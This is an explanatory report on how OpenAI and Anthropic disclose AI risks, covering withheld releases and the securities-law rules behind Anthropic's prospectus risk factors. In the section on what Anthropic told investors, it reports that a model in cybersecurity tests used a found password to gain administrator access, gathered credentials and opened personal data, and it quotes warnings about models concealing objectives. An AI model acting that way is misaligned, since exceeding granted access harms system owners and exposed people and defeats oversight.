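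Robinson spent years helping OpenAI describe its risks in public, and concluded that the company still wasn't careful enough. Constantin quotes no allegation from him that managers softened his drafts, that lawyers removed findings or that OpenAI published results it knew to be false. If the reports were broadly accurate, his resignation is more troubling for anyone who hopes that candid writing will make companies careful.

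OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That last measure directly addresses the complaint about pace. The others are sensible, but several are improvements made after something went wrong, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising. The News International reported that OpenAI was pausing training at the time, which is a larger concession than any of these. Robinson's account is one former employee's judgement, and people still at the company may see the events differently.

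### Whether candour changes a release

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour came in the week before Robinson's essay. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it after researchers raised concerns in internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that the news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. That is when a company would most like to have a new model to show.

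Anthropic has held models back too. It kept Mythos Preview from general release and described the model in its April *System Card* (2026). In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. The table lists these decisions with the findings that preceded them.

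| Model | Finding | Decision about release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Large jump in ability | Anthropic limited it to selected users |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | People could misuse its cyber abilities to cause serious damage | Anthropic gave the public a version with extra safeguards, and a small group a version with fewer |
| Model 2, August | Somewhat stronger than Mythos 5 | Anthropic planned no release |
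| GPT-6 Astra, September | "Critical" cyber ability | OpenAI released it with tighter restrictions |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Refused malicious requests least often of the models tested | Anthropic released it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Fell short of OpenAI's safety standards | OpenAI cancelled it |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 includes the test result in its opening summary. Anthropic ran the test without the additional safeguards in customers' versions, so releasing the model was not necessarily reckless. But the case shows that a company can report a bad result prominently and still release the model.

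Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint, because the reason for holding it back is unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. Specialisation and competition would be ordinary business reasons.

In the clearer cases, the companies changed their plans because of what testers found and published the report afterwards. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before it had a launch report to publish. The reports are still useful, because a company that has promised to publish test results has to run the tests, and one that has published a threshold will find it awkward to ignore a model that crosses it. But outsiders cannot tell how many of these decisions the companies would have made without a duty to publish.

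Restraint has also cost the companies little so far. Fable 5 still reached the public, and its safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the cancelled model, in November, about a month after the original launch date. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in the same way as Mythos 5, offering the safeguarded version to everyone and the less restricted one to organisations that pass a vetting process (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These measures may well be enough, but they don't show what either company would do if a finding meant giving up a year's revenue.

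Decisions about internal use may matter more than decisions about release. In August, Anthropic argued that the kinds of misalignment it considered most plausible were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If so, withholding Model 2 from the public does little to reduce the danger while Anthropic's own staff keep using it. To limit internal use in response to a risk report, Anthropic would have to restrict its own research, which the same models are speeding up.

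## Risk disclosure in stock-market filings

Anthropic and OpenAI decide much of what goes into their safety reports, but federal law requires a company that sells shares to the American public to describe what could go wrong. Investors can sue if it leaves out something important. A lawyer who would tell an engineer to write less about a danger therefore has good reason to put more warnings in a share offering.

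On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. The filing includes the prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, a total of about $81 billion.

### What the law requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both the event's probability and its magnitude, so a remote disaster can be material if it would be large enough.

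Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 enforces the rule by letting buyers sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact or omits one that the rules require. The company is liable even for honest mistakes. Its directors and the investment banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a reason to question the company about its risks before the sale, although they will mostly ask about risks that could hurt the share price.

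Companies also get less legal protection for predictions made in an initial public offering. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue forecasts. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast that proves wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and put meaningful warnings beside it. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which buyers have no history of public reports to check. A company going public can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings, which gives its lawyers another reason to include such warnings.

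Companies face less pressure to disclose after the offering. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission unless it made something the company said misleading. Section 11 has no such limit, but it applies to registration statements, not ordinary annual reports.

Suppose the voice-cloning company from the earlier examples sells 20 million shares at $25. Fraudsters have already used its software to steal $3 million. Telling investors would lower the price by $1 a share, so the company would raise $20 million less. If it hides the thefts and a newspaper reveals them, the shares fall to $19 and buyers can claim up to $6 each, or $120 million in total. Hiding the thefts pays only if the chance of having to pay that claim is below one in six. But companies usually settle such cases for much less. If this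 one expected to settle for $30 million, hiding the thefts would pay if the chance was below two in three.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Most are about matters such as competition and computing costs. News organisations quoted at length from the passages on danger to the public.

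*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

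Anthropic was more definite about misuse. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also said that criminals had already used AI in prominent cyberattacks. Anthropic said its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

Anthropic warned about loss of control, saying that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or weaken the company's systems. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage about flaws passing from one version of Claude to the next "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".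 Anthropic added that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own development until afterwards. It also said that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they had become better at concealing their objectives.

Some of the disclosed risks had already occurred. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors about unauthorised access involving four of its models during its cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

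Anthropic also presented its safety commitments as a risk to investors. It had delayed training a new base model by more than a month to better protect against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It warned that safety measures could make it progress more slowly than competitors and reduce revenue growth. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, which could lower the value of its shares.

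Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills, comparing Anthropic with other companies going public, called it unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared it with Anthropic's own earlier statements and thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He objected that existential risk appeared only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a view that the phrase "Concerns have been raised" describes mildly.

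### SpaceX and the length of warnings

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risk factors, by Ortutay's count. That is at most about 15% of its filing, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic was franker about AI, because a short section can contain a blunt warning. SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to warn about, so AI can account for only part of its 38 pages.

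Word counts are no better as a guide. According to Mills, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, while the one in Meta's offering had 15,600. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400, so much of the length must come from how lawyers now draft these documents. The SEC asks for a concise discussion and requires a summary when the section runs past 15 pages, and Anthropic's is six times that length.

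### Loss to shareholders and harm to others

In a risk factor, a company warns investors that it could lose money, whereas an impact assessment covers harm to other people. If the voice-cloning company were worth $2 billion when it went public, its lawyers would write about the false bank warning in a risk factor, and its engineers would write about it in an impact assessment.

| | Risk factor | Impact assessment |
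|---|---|---|
| Entry | "Misuse of our products could harm our reputation and expose us to litigation" | A caller clones a bank chief's voice and tells hundreds of thousands of customers that the bank is failing |
| Loss counted | Up to $2 billion, to shareholders | $10 billion, to everyone affected |
| Probability | The rule does not require one | 1 in 1,000 each year |
| Safeguard | "Our safeguards may fail" | A limit on how many calls one voice can make in an hour |
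| Person responsible | None | Head of account security, by name |

A risk disclosure written by a company's lawyers could satisfy an investor's lawyer without helping anyone prevent the harm it describes, such as a bank run. SEC staff also tend to discourage companies from describing their safeguards in the risk factors section, because reassurance weakens the warning.

As with damages, the loss is capped at what the company is worth, so shareholders have no more reason to fear a $1 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one. The two documents can even present the same decision in opposite ways. Anthropic's month of extra security work would be a safeguard in an impact assessment, but in the prospectus it is an example of how safety can hold the business back.

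Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. This document would resemble a published impact assessment. Investors would have no obvious reason to enforce it, so a regulator or the people at risk would need the power to challenge it.

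### Warnings about things that have already happened

A company can mislead investors with a warning that is literally true. For example, the warning "Our safeguards could fail" suggests that they haven't failed yet, or at least not seriously. Two cases against technology companies were mainly about this problem.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. According to investors who later sued, Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest", and senior executives chose to keep quiet. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors that privacy and security failures could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told them that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal*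 revealed the flaw that October.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the central claims in *In re Alphabet* (2021) to proceed. It held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already occurred. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the flaw before filing the reports, but the court did not accept that the fix made the omission harmless. The company settled in 2024 for $350 million.

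The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and Facebook knew of the problem from 2015. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business. Facebook later argued that this warning was accurate because its business had not yet suffered at the time. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and let investors sue, because the improper access had already occurred, even if it had not yet damaged Facebook.

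Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in November 2024 and dismissed it the same month without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, but other courts need not follow it. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future that do not imply anything about the past. Facebook's argument has some merit, because a large company suffers minor breaches constantly, and if it had to list them all, readers would struggle to find the serious ones. Neither Ninth Circuit ruling found that the company had committed fraud, because the court was deciding only whether the investors' claims could proceed.

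Anthropic's wording fits these rulings. In line with *Alphabet*, it acknowledges that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and its account of the four models states outright what happened. The end of the sentence about safeguards is less careful, because there Anthropic wrote that they "may fail to operate as intended". An investor could object to that "may" because of the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's automated filters, but the claim would be weak, since Anthropic had disclosed the gap two months before it filed.

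### Boilerplate or admission

One view is that these documents list every risk without informing readers. Lawyers gain little by leaving a risk out and take on some liability if they do, so they include remote dangers beside likely ones and give no probabilities. In September, before Anthropic filed, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a parody risk factor offering no guarantee that a company's products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization", and the wording in the real filing was similar.

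Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offering price, according to EconoTimes. Perhaps few buyers read the warnings, but the price may already have reflected them because Anthropic had been making similar ones in public for years. Extinction is also hard to price, since no other investment would be safer from it.

The other view is that a public admission makes it harder to deny later that a danger was foreseeable. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that its models could help someone make a weapon. If that happened and the victims sued, their lawyers could quote the prospectus as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger, without going through discovery or arguing about privilege. Anthropic and its lawyers put the phrase "existential risks to humanity" in a public document, while General Motors had told its engineers not to write "apocalyptic"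 at all.

A general warning about weapons in a filing doesn't identify a missing safeguard or an employee who ignored a test result. Victims would need the internal assessments to identify either, so the admission in the filing settles only part of a negligence case, probably the easier part.

Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks some parts still matter. That description is mostly right for the forecasts. The accounts of past events, such as the unauthorised access and the delayed training run, are the most useful parts to outsiders. Securities law is better at getting companies to disclose such incidents than at making them look for catastrophes that haven't happened. A company that never tests for a danger can cover it with one vague sentence, and an investor would struggle to prove that the sentence should have been more specific.

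Anthropic must now update its risk factors every year and report material changes each quarter. If it had a serious new breakout and told investors that nothing had materially changed, it would be repeating what Alphabet did in 2018.
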